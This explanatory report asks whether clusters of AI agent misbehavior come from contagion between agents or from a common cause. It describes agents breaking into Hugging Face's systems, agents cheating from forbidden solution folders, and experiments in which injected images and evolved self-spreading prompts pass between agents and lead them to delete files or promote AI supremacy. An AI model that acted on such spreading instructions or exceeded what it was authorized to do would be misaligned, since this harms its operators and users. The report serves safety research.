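# Telling contagion from common cause when many AI agents misbehave alike

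## Why copies of one model can fail together

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a task over many steps, working on files, websites and other software. Companies often run hundreds of agents on a single model, and sometimes many of them do the same forbidden thing within a short time. One agent may have started it and the others picked it up from what that agent wrote. Or each agent may have done it independently, because they all run on the same model, under the same instructions, on the same kind of task. The difference matters because cutting agents off from one another stops only the first kind of failure. The question became pressing in July 2026, when agents at the AI developer OpenAI, whose operators meant them to work independently, exchanged notes through an internal store of software packages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts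 AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both describe the episode.

### Weights, context and chance

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set in training and do not change in ordinary use. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software around it then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random picking, called sampling, explains why ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, the example that opens Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero,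 the software always picks the most probable token, but even then commercial services do not reliably return the same output.

A model's context is the text it reads at each step. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, to a working memory, distinct from the data the model was trained on. The context holds whatever is specific to the current job, including the operator's instructions, the task, and the record of what the agent has done so far.

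*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. The context therefore grows with every turn, while the model's weights stay the same.

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model, with its own context and the same weights as every other copy. The philosopher Chalmers similarly argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to something bound to one thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Because each instance has its own context, one can go wrong while the others behave. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from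 Tencent, bases its account of spreading misbehavior on this separation. In its model, a change in context alone can make an agent unsound, and a session can start clean again after an operator resets it.

Copies are nevertheless very alike. Two instances with the same weights and the same opening context face identical probabilities at the first step and differ only in which option is randomly sampled. If the model puts 90 percent on one choice, about nine copies in ten will make it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a small example in which 30 agents on one model came online together to build a computer game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code store) under the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The example is only suggestive, because the agents also shared a forum and a code store, so a few of them might have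 seen the name before they chose it. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw in a design recurs in every instance of it, and that a workforce of people who think for themselves has no real equivalent.

### Where one agent's text reaches another

Instances do not share a context, so one can influence another only through something that passes between them, which for language models is nearly always text. An agent can send a direct message, but it can also leave a file in a shared folder, a post on a message board, a comment in a codebase, an entry in a memory store that later sessions consult, or a file on the server from which other agents install software. Text left this way outlasts the session in which it was written, so the writer and reader need not run at the same time. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted seldom built systems of deliberately connected agents, but their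 agents could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

Some of these routes exist without the operator's knowledge. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running agent evaluations, taken from 15 public code repositories, and looked for paths between sessions that should be isolated from each other. One tool, mini-SWE-agent, puts each coding agent in a container, a walled-off environment inside a computer, but by default the containers share a network. The researchers started a small service in one container and, from a second container, read three newly created markers from it exactly as written. When they tried the same thing with Harbor, which gives each project its own network, the request timed out. Neither test involved a language model, and the researchers supplied the address themselves, so the mini-SWE-agent result shows that a path was open but not whether an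 agent would find it.

Exposure means that an agent has read another agent's output, not just that it had access to it. A thousand agents may have access to a message board that only twelve of them ever open. Wu and colleagues likewise count an available path as a contact only when the receiving agent takes in what came along it. Exposure doesn't always have an effect, since an agent can read a bad suggestion and ignore it.

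### What counts as misbehavior

In this report, an agent misbehaves when it acts outside what its operator authorized. Authorization, as Reid and colleagues use the word, is a mandate from the person or organization the agent acts for. Being able to do something does not make it authorized. A coding agent that writes a program full of errors has not misbehaved, but one that hands in a perfect program copied from an answer file its instructions put off limits has. Motive does not matter under this definition, and only acts count, so an agent that considers a forbidden step and drops it has not misbehaved. Wu and colleagues also count proposing a prohibited action, so their class of "rogue" agents is somewhat larger.

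### Contagion, common cause and homophily

The first explanation is contagion, which works like influenza. Each patient catches the virus from someone who already has it, and if the first few had stayed home, most of the others would have stayed well. Contagion among agents spreads through text instead of a virus. An agent misbehaves because of something another agent said, wrote or left behind, and would not have done so without it.

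If forty wedding guests fall ill in one night because they all ate the same chicken, the chicken is a common cause. It made each guest ill without any guest infecting another. Throwing out the chicken would have prevented the illnesses, but seating the guests at separate tables would not. For agents, the common cause may be the weights, a prompt, a task, a tool or a web page that they share.

Similar individuals tend to come into contact, a tendency called homophily. Two smokers may become friends because they both smoke on the pavement outside their office, and a colleague who sees them there together every morning might wrongly conclude that one led the other to start. Agents can come into contact this way too. Those stuck on the same hard problem may search the same parts of a network and find the same message board, already partly inclined to take the shortcut posted there.

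Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, use the old parental question about following a friend off a bridge to distinguish three reasons Ian might follow Joey. Joey's example might inspire him to jump. The two might have become friends through a shared taste for thrills that leads both to jump. Or both might be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940. Shalizi and Thomas test for contagion by asking what happens if someone restrains Joey, which tends to keep Ian on the bridge if there is contagion between the two and makes no difference to Ian if there is none.

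Homophily and common cause can overlap. In *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, Ogburn (2017) imagines two students who both gain weight after fast food restaurants replace the grocery store and gym in their neighborhood. If they also became friends because they were neighbors, their case is an example of both.

The word "spread" can mislead here because it can describe either contagion or a common cause. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, separates "agent-agent spread", in which bad ideas pass between agents, from "environment-agent spread", in which a feature of a shared environment, such as a much-visited website, makes many agents misbehave at once. Agent-agent spread is contagion, while environment-agent spread is a common cause unless another agent put the feature there.

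### One notation for both

Statisticians handle such questions with potential outcomes. Ogburn defines a potential outcome as the result we would have seen for an individual if we had been able to set that individual's exposure to a chosen value. Let Y(m, c) be 1 if an agent misbehaves when it has read messages m under shared conditions c, and 0 if it does not. Here m is everything the agent has read from other agents, with ∅ meaning that it has read no messages from them, and c is what the agents have in common: weights, instructions, task, tools, and any web page that no agent wrote.

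Contagion means that Y changes when m is removed and c stays fixed:

Y(m, c) = 1 and Y(∅, c) = 0.

A common cause means that Y changes when c is altered, say to c′, and m stays fixed. The cleanest comparison keeps m empty, so that no other agent's influence can enter:

Y(∅, c) = 1 and Y(∅, c′) = 0.

Changing only one of c and m is difficult. If an operator rewrites the instructions for every agent, the agents will also write different messages to each other, so m changes along with c, and either change could have caused a drop in misbehavior. Defining m also requires care. Ogburn describes three friends, Alex, Andy and Ari, each of whom influences the other two. Asking what Alex would have done had Andy behaved differently is incomplete unless the question also specifies what Ari did. For agents, this means that m has to include everything an agent read, and a comparison that removes one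 message has to keep the others the same.

Sampling adds a complication that is less obvious with people in a social network. The same agent with the same m and c may misbehave in one run and not in the next, so "Y changes" has to mean that the probability of Y = 1 changes. A single run is weak evidence of that probability, but an actual incident usually provides only one. The log then contains one value of Y for each agent, given what it read and the conditions that day, and investigators have to infer what Y would have been otherwise.

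### Forty agents in a hundred

In a hypothetical case, a hundred instances of one model each get a programming exercise. The solutions are in an unlocked folder that the instructions forbid them to open. By evening, 40 agents have opened the folder and copied from it. That count alone does not establish whether the behavior spread from agent to agent or had a common cause.

In the first history, a faulty test program prints the folder's location in an error message. Every agent sees this message, and each has a 40 percent chance of giving in. The agents don't read anything from each other.

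In the second history, the error message is harmless, and an agent on its own has a 1 percent chance of finding the folder. Agent 17 finds it early in the morning and leaves a note about it in a workspace that all 100 agents can open. Of the other 99 agents, 78 read the note and 39 of those act on it, which makes 40 including agent 17.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that cheated | 40 | 40 |
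| Agents that read another agent's note | 0 | 78 |
| Chance of cheating with no note, Y(∅, c) = 1 | 40% | 1% |
| Chance of cheating after reading the note, Y(m, c) = 1 | no note existed | 50% |

The first row shows what an operator sees at the end of the day, which is the same in both columns. Locking the folder would not reveal which history occurred either, because the cheating depended on the open folder whether a note or an error message prompted it. The histories differ in the third row, which shows what the agents would have done if no one had sent them a message.

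To tell contagion from common cause here, an operator could find out which of the 40 agents had read the note, and whether they did so before or after opening the folder. It would help to know whether they all used the same unusual command that agent 17 wrote down, and whether a second group, given the same exercise but no access to the workspace, cheated as often. The operator could also delete the note and rerun one of the other 39 agents from just before it read the note, enough times to average out chance.

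Repeating the whole day would also help distinguish the two histories, if it were feasible. Under the first, the count would be around 40, and between about 30 and 50 in 95 percent of repetitions. Under the second, the chance that none of the hundred agents finds the folder unaided is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. On those days nobody would write a note, and the count would be zero.

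## The case for a common cause: same model, same task, same trigger

When many copies of one model do the same wrong thing, the simplest explanation is that each did it independently. The copies share the same weights, so a situation that makes one likely to misbehave makes them all equally likely to misbehave. If 40 of 100 agents open a forbidden folder, an investigator who holds this view first checks what all 100 were shown, then whether they messaged each other. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary mistakes rather than misbehavior, because researchers can easily ask many models the same question, or ask one model many times, without letting the runs communicate.

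### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, the study used only the questions both got wrong, since two good models agree on most questions by being right. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair agreed 42 percent of the time, against an expected 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling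 for company and architecture. In a 2026 benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Random choice is a lenient standard, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times, and estimated each pair's chance agreement from the wrong answers of the other 36. Some excess agreement remained, roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Their correction makes sense for measuring how similar two models are. An investigator of a cluster of failures should probably not apply it, because a tempting wrong option in a task that every agent was given is itself a common cause.

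As expected, copies of one model agree more than different models do. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions, then estimated the correlation between the hidden scores behind two sets of votes. The correlation was about 0.6 between models from different families. For repeated runs of one model, with random sampling switched on, the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84.

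A vote has only two possible values, so agents can easily agree by chance. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colors, and each model saw every image three times. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. Such matches would almost never happen by chance.

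Agents in a real deployment rarely receive exactly the same text, so it matters whether their agreement survives small changes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on several versions of financial questions, including paraphrases, translations and versions with the options reordered. Sixty percent of all wrong answers came on questions where the model answered almost the same way across versions, and in 78 percent of those cases it gave one identical wrong answer to every version. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made a larger change, pairing each question about mortgage applications with two different sets of documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to answer wrongly on one set when it had answered wrongly on the other as when it had answered correctly. For the other models the ratio ranged from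 3.0 to 6.8.

Copies of an agent can reach the same wrong result even though each takes many steps, with a random choice at every step, and their contexts diverge as they work. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes repeated runs of coding agents on 50 tasks per model. GPT-5 failed consistently on 19 of them and Llama 4 on 33, and on such tasks the separate runs tended to converge on the same wrong fix. Claude's runs were also consistent, but their fixes were mostly correct.

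Agents can fail alike without sharing weights. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat that warranted launching an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Their programs were individually very reliable over a million random tests, but on some inputs eight of the 27 failed together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 programs written by AI coding agents from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification called for the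 smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

The overlap also grows with difficulty. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, generated solutions to 224 programming problems with twelve models and counted how often pairs of solutions failed the same tests. The average pair shared more failures than independence predicts, by about 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests and about 3.4 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Failures overlapped more between solutions from the same model than between solutions from different models, and the gap was wider on edge cases.

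None of these studies measured misbehavior, and a model that always gives the same geometry answers could still be erratic about breaking rules. But the same weights produce both kinds of choice, and adding one sentence to the instructions can raise the rate of cheating among agents that work alone. Hard tasks and tempting shortcuts therefore probably lead copies to the same forbidden actions, just as they lead them to the same wrong answers.

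### A trigger in the shared environment

In the studies above, the common cause was in the question itself. Agents at work also share surroundings, where the "environment-agent spread" that Anderson describes can begin. He mentions popular websites and the single code repository in which a whole AI company may keep its software. The agents there might be responding to an argument that is unusually persuasive to language models, or to a backdoor trigger, an input that sets off a behavior planted in the model during training.

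When misbehavior spreads from agent to agent, each newly affected agent can affect others, so the number of sources grows, whereas a page or file remains a single source however many agents it affects. The damage it does depends on how many agents open it and how many of those misbehave as a result. If 400 of 1,000 agents open a bad file and 60 percent of them misbehave, while 1 percent of the other 600 misbehave anyway, the operator will count about 246 cases. Shutting down the first 50 offenders would not stop the rest of the 400 from misbehaving, because they are reading the same file. Anderson cautions that such failures have many possible explanations, and that the expected correlation between copies depends on which is right.

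### Ten failures or six hundred

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents a day, none of which can read another's output, and each has a 1 percent chance of misbehaving. The expected number of misbehaving agents is 10, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. On most days the count will fall between 4 and 16. A count of 100 or more has a probability of about 1 in 10^64, so an operator who saw one could be sure that an assumption behind the calculation was wrong.

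The calculation assumes that the agents act independently and that each one's chance of misbehaving is 1 percent every day. The second assumption could be the wrong one. Suppose one day in twenty has a trigger, perhaps a broken test program, that raises the chance to 60 percent. Even with no contact between the agents, about 10 would misbehave on an ordinary day and about 600 on a trigger day, rarely fewer than 570 or more than 630.

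The long-run average is then 39.5 a day (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 600). If each agent had a fixed 3.95 percent chance every day, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 6. With the trigger it is about 129. Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that counts vary more than independent events with one fixed probability would allow. Let p(c) be the chance that an agent misbehaves under conditions c when it has read nothing from other agents, and let N be the number of agents. The variance of the daily count is

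N × E[p(c)(1 − p(c))] + N² × Var[p(c)],

where E and Var are the average and the variance over days. In the example the two terms come to about 21 and 16,535. Sampling luck in each agent contributes the small number, and the difference between one kind of day and another contributes the large one. Since the large term grows with the square of N, a bigger fleet makes the clusters more conspicuous relative to chance.

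The same arithmetic makes agents look connected when they are not. An agent picked at random has about a 4 percent chance of misbehaving. If the operator learns that another agent misbehaved on the same day, the probability rises to 46 percent even though nothing passed between the two, because the other agent's failure is evidence that a trigger was present.

Hard questions can be a common cause of errors across models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine were right on 290.

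*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) comes closest to a direct demonstration. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Each model answered each question about 350 times before any copy saw another's answer. Across questions, the errors of two copies correlated at 0.906. When they subtracted the average error a model made on each question, the remaining errors of two copies in one team correlated at only −0.01 to 0.03. So the copies did act independently once the question was fixed, and nearly all their resemblance came from the question. Thirty copies averaged out mistakes about as well as 1.1 independent ones would.

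Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies debate each other. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 percent but barely changed the error the copies shared. This result may not apply to misbehavior, because the copies were guessing at arithmetic and none of them proposed a shortcut.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how large a cluster of failures a common cause can produce without contagion. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a configuration update for the Windows version of its Falcon security software at 04:09 UTC on July 19. The software expected 20 input fields and the update had 21, according to The Independent. When a machine loaded the file, the software read memory out of bounds and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, but by then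 it had been live long enough to crash more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

Millions of machines failed identically within 78 minutes because each had received the same update file. No machine had infected another, though the pattern could pass for a fast computer worm. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that Falcon on Linux and macOS does not use the file, so those systems kept running. A Mac on the same office network as crashed PCs was in no danger from them. Disconnecting the PCs from one another would not have helped unless it also cut them off from the update.

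The faulty file crashed these PCs mechanically, but a trigger only changes the probability that a language model agent will misbehave. If a trigger raises that probability to 60 percent, about 40 percent of the agents that encounter it will still behave well, so their good behavior is not evidence that the trigger was harmless.

### Testing the explanation

A common cause should also affect agents that never had contact with the others. Suppose that on a trigger day in the example above, 200 of the 1,000 agents ran with no path to the rest. The trigger alone should make about 120 of them misbehave, give or take 14. If only five did, the trigger could not explain the cluster by itself. The comparison is fair only if the isolated agents encountered the same trigger, which isolation can prevent. For example, an agent without network access may be unable to open the web page that set off the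 others.

The common-cause explanation is too easy to invoke. Identical weights give copies the same probability of misbehaving, so if that probability is 1 percent, we would expect ten failures in a thousand and no cluster. The trigger has to account for the cluster, and the trigger in the arithmetic above was made up. Anyone free to choose how often triggers occur and how strong they are can fit almost any series of daily counts. The claim becomes testable when someone names the trigger and shows that fresh copies, which have read nothing from other agents, misbehave at a similar rate when they encounter it but not otherwise.

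Even then, a common cause cannot explain everything. Anderson reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, agents used exploits that other agents had posted, and one reasoned that it should carry on because of "peers doing it". A common cause can give many copies the same inclination, and two copies may well discover the same exploit separately, but it cannot explain how an agent knows what its peers are doing. Anderson doubts that the agents would have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the inclination may have come first. But an agent that was only exploring, and then read that others had gone ahead and how, gained a reason and a method that did not come from its weights or its task.

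## The case for contagion: misbehavior passed from agent to agent

An agent that learns a forbidden method from another agent can pass it on, so one failure can grow into hundreds. Contagion is most attractive as an explanation when agents rarely misbehave on their own. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1 percent chance of opening a forbidden folder and 300 of them open it in one afternoon, a note circulating among them would explain the cluster without any trigger. Researchers have tested the idea mostly by planting something harmful in one agent, or putting it into an agent's context, and counting how many agents took it up.

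### From one deviation to many

Wu and colleagues, who found open paths between supposedly separate agents in public evaluation tools, also describe in detail how misbehavior could spread along such paths. It begins with what they call an accidental mutation, when an agent doing ordinary work finds a prohibited shortcut that no other agent suggested. Another agent then reads something the first one wrote, and may ignore the shortcut or adopt it. If it adopts the shortcut, its own messages can pass it to more agents. An affected agent can recover if it notices that it is doing something prohibited and stops, or if an operator resets it, but it can later adopt the shortcut again.

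The contagion account depends on agents being more likely to join in misbehavior than to start it. An agent might almost never think of cheating by itself, yet go along with cheating that looks like work already under way. Large clusters of cheating could then occur even though agents rarely cheat independently.

Let p be the chance that an agent deviates unprompted at any one decision. If a fleet of agents makes M independent decisions, the chance of at least one deviation is

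1 − (1 − p)^M.

If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of deviating on each decision, it has a 0.1 percent chance of deviating at least once in 100 decisions. Among 1,000 such agents, the chance that at least one deviates is 63 percent. Real decisions are not independent, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster.

Suppose k agents read what the first one wrote, and each independently adopts the shortcut with probability q. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With ten readers and a q of 20 percent, the chance is 89 percent.

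Whether the chain keeps growing depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects. In the simplest case,

R = d × q,

where d is the average number of agents that an affected agent reaches before it recovers or someone stops it. If two agents an hour read its notes and it carries on for two hours, d is 4. Suppose a fifth of the readers adopt the shortcut. Then R is 0.8, each generation is smaller than the last on average, and a chain that starts with one agent will involve 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first. If half the readers adopt it, R is 2, and the expected number of new cases doubles each time until the chain runs short of new readers. Even then, about 9 percent of chains would die out early by luck if every affected agent reached exactly four others. An operator who caught each affected agent after half an hour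 instead of two hours would reduce d to 1 and R to 0.5. The average chain would then involve only two agents, although half the readers would still adopt the shortcut.

R does not depend on p, so making agents less likely to deviate unprompted reduces the number of outbreaks but not how far each one spreads. A low failure rate among agents tested alone is therefore weak evidence about a connected fleet. When different models share a channel, q depends on which model writes and which reads, and Wu and colleagues replace the single product with a matrix of rates whose largest eigenvalue serves as R. They did not estimate R for any real fleet, which would require records of which agents read what, which acted on it and when they stopped.

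### Following an unsafe example

They did measure something close to q. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 simulated office and technical scenarios, such as a customer refund, a software release and the shutdown of a model. In each, the agent has four tools. Two inspect the situation, one carries out a prohibited action and one resolves the matter safely. Each model faced every scenario under three conditions: a legitimate task, a direct malicious request, and an unsafe history.

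To make the histories, the researchers gave the malicious request to a Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals. The model inspected the situation and issued the prohibited command, and the researchers cut the record just before the command ran. They gave this record to the agent under test as the work done so far, with the instruction "Continue." A log that the agent could not alter recorded whether it carried out the prohibited action. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model did so, for the four models that could receive the unfinished command in its original form.

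| Model | Legitimate task | Direct malicious request | Unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The unsafe history raised the rate of harm by 5 to 45 percentage points over the direct request. In nine scenarios, DeepSeek did harm after the history but not when asked directly, and the reverse never happened. Qwen obeyed the direct request in 18 of the 20 scenarios, so there was little room for the history to increase harm.

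Wu and colleagues focus on the last two columns. Both conditions contain the same malicious goal, so comparing them isolates the effect of inherited work. For contagion as defined here, the difference between the first and last columns matters more, because the question is what the agent would have done if it had read nothing from another agent. That difference is large, at 40 to 95 points. But the agent received the record as its own unfinished job, with an instruction to continue, and it might give much less weight to another agent's post on a message board.

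In a smaller experiment, the researchers cut the histories earlier, after about a quarter, half or three quarters of the text. DeepSeek did harm in none of these runs, compared with 85 percent of runs with the full history. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of 60 runs, all among the 22 where the cut fell after a complete command. The experiment was exploratory, and the runs with a complete command also differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that a working command or exploit may spread more easily than an argument for using one.

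Wu and colleagues state that the benchmark does not show how often agents deviate naturally. A model that did no harm in 20 legitimate tasks could still have a true rate of harm as high as 13.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, that rate would produce about 139 failures without contagion. The benchmark also covers only one step from one agent to the next. None of the tested agents had the chance to find a channel, write to it and affect others, so the results do not demonstrate a cascade. A harmless run does not necessarily mean that the agent recovered, because timeouts and unfinished attempts also count as harmless. For example, DeepSeek's 60 runs with shortened histories all ended without harm, but none produced a safe solution.

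### Chains in simulated populations

Researchers had already produced longer chains in simulations by 2024. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text. In every round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair sent the other a picture and a question. The researchers put a specially altered image into one agent's memory. Agents that stored the image tended to pick it when they next sent a picture, and it made them ask harmful questions and give harmful answers. After 27 to 31 rounds it had affected nearly all of the million agents.

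Gu and colleagues also showed that the image dies out if β is no greater than 2γ, where β is the chance that a sender passes it on and γ is the chance that an agent loses it in a given round. An agent is the sender in only half the rounds, so early in the outbreak it passes the image to about β/2 others per round for about 1/γ rounds. The reproduction number is therefore β/(2γ), and the condition keeps it at or below 1.

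*Prompt Infection* (2024) found that harmful text instructions worked better in most scenarios when they also told each agent to copy them to the next one. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that infection in decentralized networks followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off, and that it spread faster when all agents shared one message history.

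In attacks of this kind, memory software does much of the copying by storing incoming text and images unchanged. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead studied whether agents would spread an idea by persuading each other. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes the agents that adopt it pass it on. To create one, they had a language model, Kimi K2.5, write prompts meant to instill an idea and the urge to share it. They scored each prompt by how well it spread among test agents, had Kimi rewrite the better ones, and repeated this over many generations.

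Their first setting was a team of six agents. Five worked through a list of programming tasks, while the sixth carried the planted idea and could only send messages. The ideas included whale welfare, AI welfare, the dominance of one country and AI supremacy over humans. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. AI welfare spread in nearly every model. AI supremacy spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in GPT-5.4 or the two Claude models tested. In one run on whale welfare, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to translate whale calls, and agents that had started without the idea recruited each other to the project.

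Much of the spread in this setting came directly from the planted agent. When it could contact only one teammate, who could then talk to the rest, the ideas usually did not spread past that teammate. So the researchers also built a chain. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, then had their contexts wiped, leaving only files. Agents that had picked up the idea then met a new set of clean agents, and this repeated for up to ten steps.

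Papadopoulos and colleagues had to evolve new prompts for this chain because many of the old ones faded or changed as they spread. One message about American dominance began by telling agents that their existence depended on American technology, and several steps later it had become a note about depending on Linux servers. Prompts that demanded word-for-word copying held up better. The researchers also evolved prompts that made agents take actions such as creating an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, deleting a user's files or running an unknown installation script. These prompts spread at a fairly steady rate from one step to the next.

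The message spread more often when an agent stored it in the file that the software loaded into its instructions at the start of every session. When the message was in that file, 55 percent of attempts to infect the next agent succeeded, compared with 17 percent when it was elsewhere. Those other attempts usually failed because the agent never mentioned the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that if each meeting passes the idea on with probability p, the idea will tend to spread to more and more agents when each agent meets more than 1/p others, which is the same threshold as R = 1. At 55 percent, two meetings are enough, while at 17 percent it takes six.

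Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the messages on even when the researchers wrote them into its instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with no task or defined role were easiest to infect. Those with a programming task often forgot to pass the message on, and agents that were told they were on a social network trusted the message less.

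A short warning in the agents' instructions about self-spreading ideas stopped the action messages completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve messages that would get around it, using Claude Haiku 4.5, but none spread past the first agent in more than 150 attempts. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its files. The warning may be less effective against ordinary bad advice, because it told agents to be suspicious when asked to do something and pass it on, and a post explaining how to break into a server contains no such request.

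### A persona that came from the writer

The evolved prompts sounded alike whatever idea they carried. They mentioned consciousness, resonance, survival after memory loss and networks of "nodes", often in the style of science fiction. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* interprets this as a sign that some themes may inherently spread more easily between AI systems.

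The evidence for that is weaker than the article suggests. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked Kimi for fresh prompts and did not select them for spread, yet most themes were about as common in these as in the evolved prompts. Consciousness and persistence, for instance, appeared in 96 percent of the fresh prompts and 99 percent of the evolved ones. When the researchers removed references to memory wipes and similar cues from their request, the 96 percent figure fell to 53 percent. Other models produced similar themes when asked to write such prompts. Removing the themes tended to make the ideas spread less well, especially the harmful ones, but some prompts without the themes spread well.

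So the persona seems to come mainly from how language models write when asked for a self-spreading idea. Two agents that both start writing about resonance and nodes may not have learned to do so from each other, even in a population where an idea is spreading.

### When a file carries the idea

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that never exchanged messages and worked only on files that their users shared with each other. The researchers planted harmful instructions in a few files. An assistant that read one of these files could store the instructions in its memory and write them into later files. An outside server helped by restoring a clean copy of the text each time.

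Among assistants that read an infected file, between 69 percent (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 100 percent (DeepSeek V4 Pro) adopted the planted goal. Far fewer assistants came across one, since only 18 to 55 percent of the files that clean assistants read were infected. In populations of 30, assistants infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and the number fell below 1 as clean assistants became scarce. The early figure is more useful than the average over all cases in a finished outbreak, which is always below 1 because each case has at most one source and the planted cases have none.

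The spread was also uneven. Just over half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 percent of transmissions. Finding that most misbehaving agents influenced no others therefore does not rule out contagion. One file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. In the log, this might have looked much like the faulty CrowdStrike update, in which a single source affected many machines, but an agent had written this file, and the agents that read it could write more such files.

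### Planted seeds and real incidents

These experiments showed that misbehavior can pass between agents. In all of them, however, researchers supplied the first harmful idea, and in many they refined it until it spread. A critic can therefore accept every result and still doubt that misbehavior passed between agents in a particular incident, where nobody wrote a message designed to spread and the agents may have had a common trigger.

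The one check on a real population supports the critic. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 1.4 million posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found some 2,000 that seemed intended to make agents spread a message. A few accounts produced most of the related posts. In one case, seven accounts that posted in lockstep asked readers to repeat an invitation in all their future posts. Some other agents complied, but the activity soon died out when the seven stopped. The researchers concluded that probably no mind virus had spread successfully on the site. One imitation religion continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down, but humans may have helped.

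Self-copying messages can emerge without a researcher designing them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report of instructions that copied themselves into emails, files and chat messages. They emerged while OpenAI was training its models against simulated attacks, and OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. The training rewarded successful attacks, so this case differs from one in which an ordinary agent finds a shortcut by chance and tells others.

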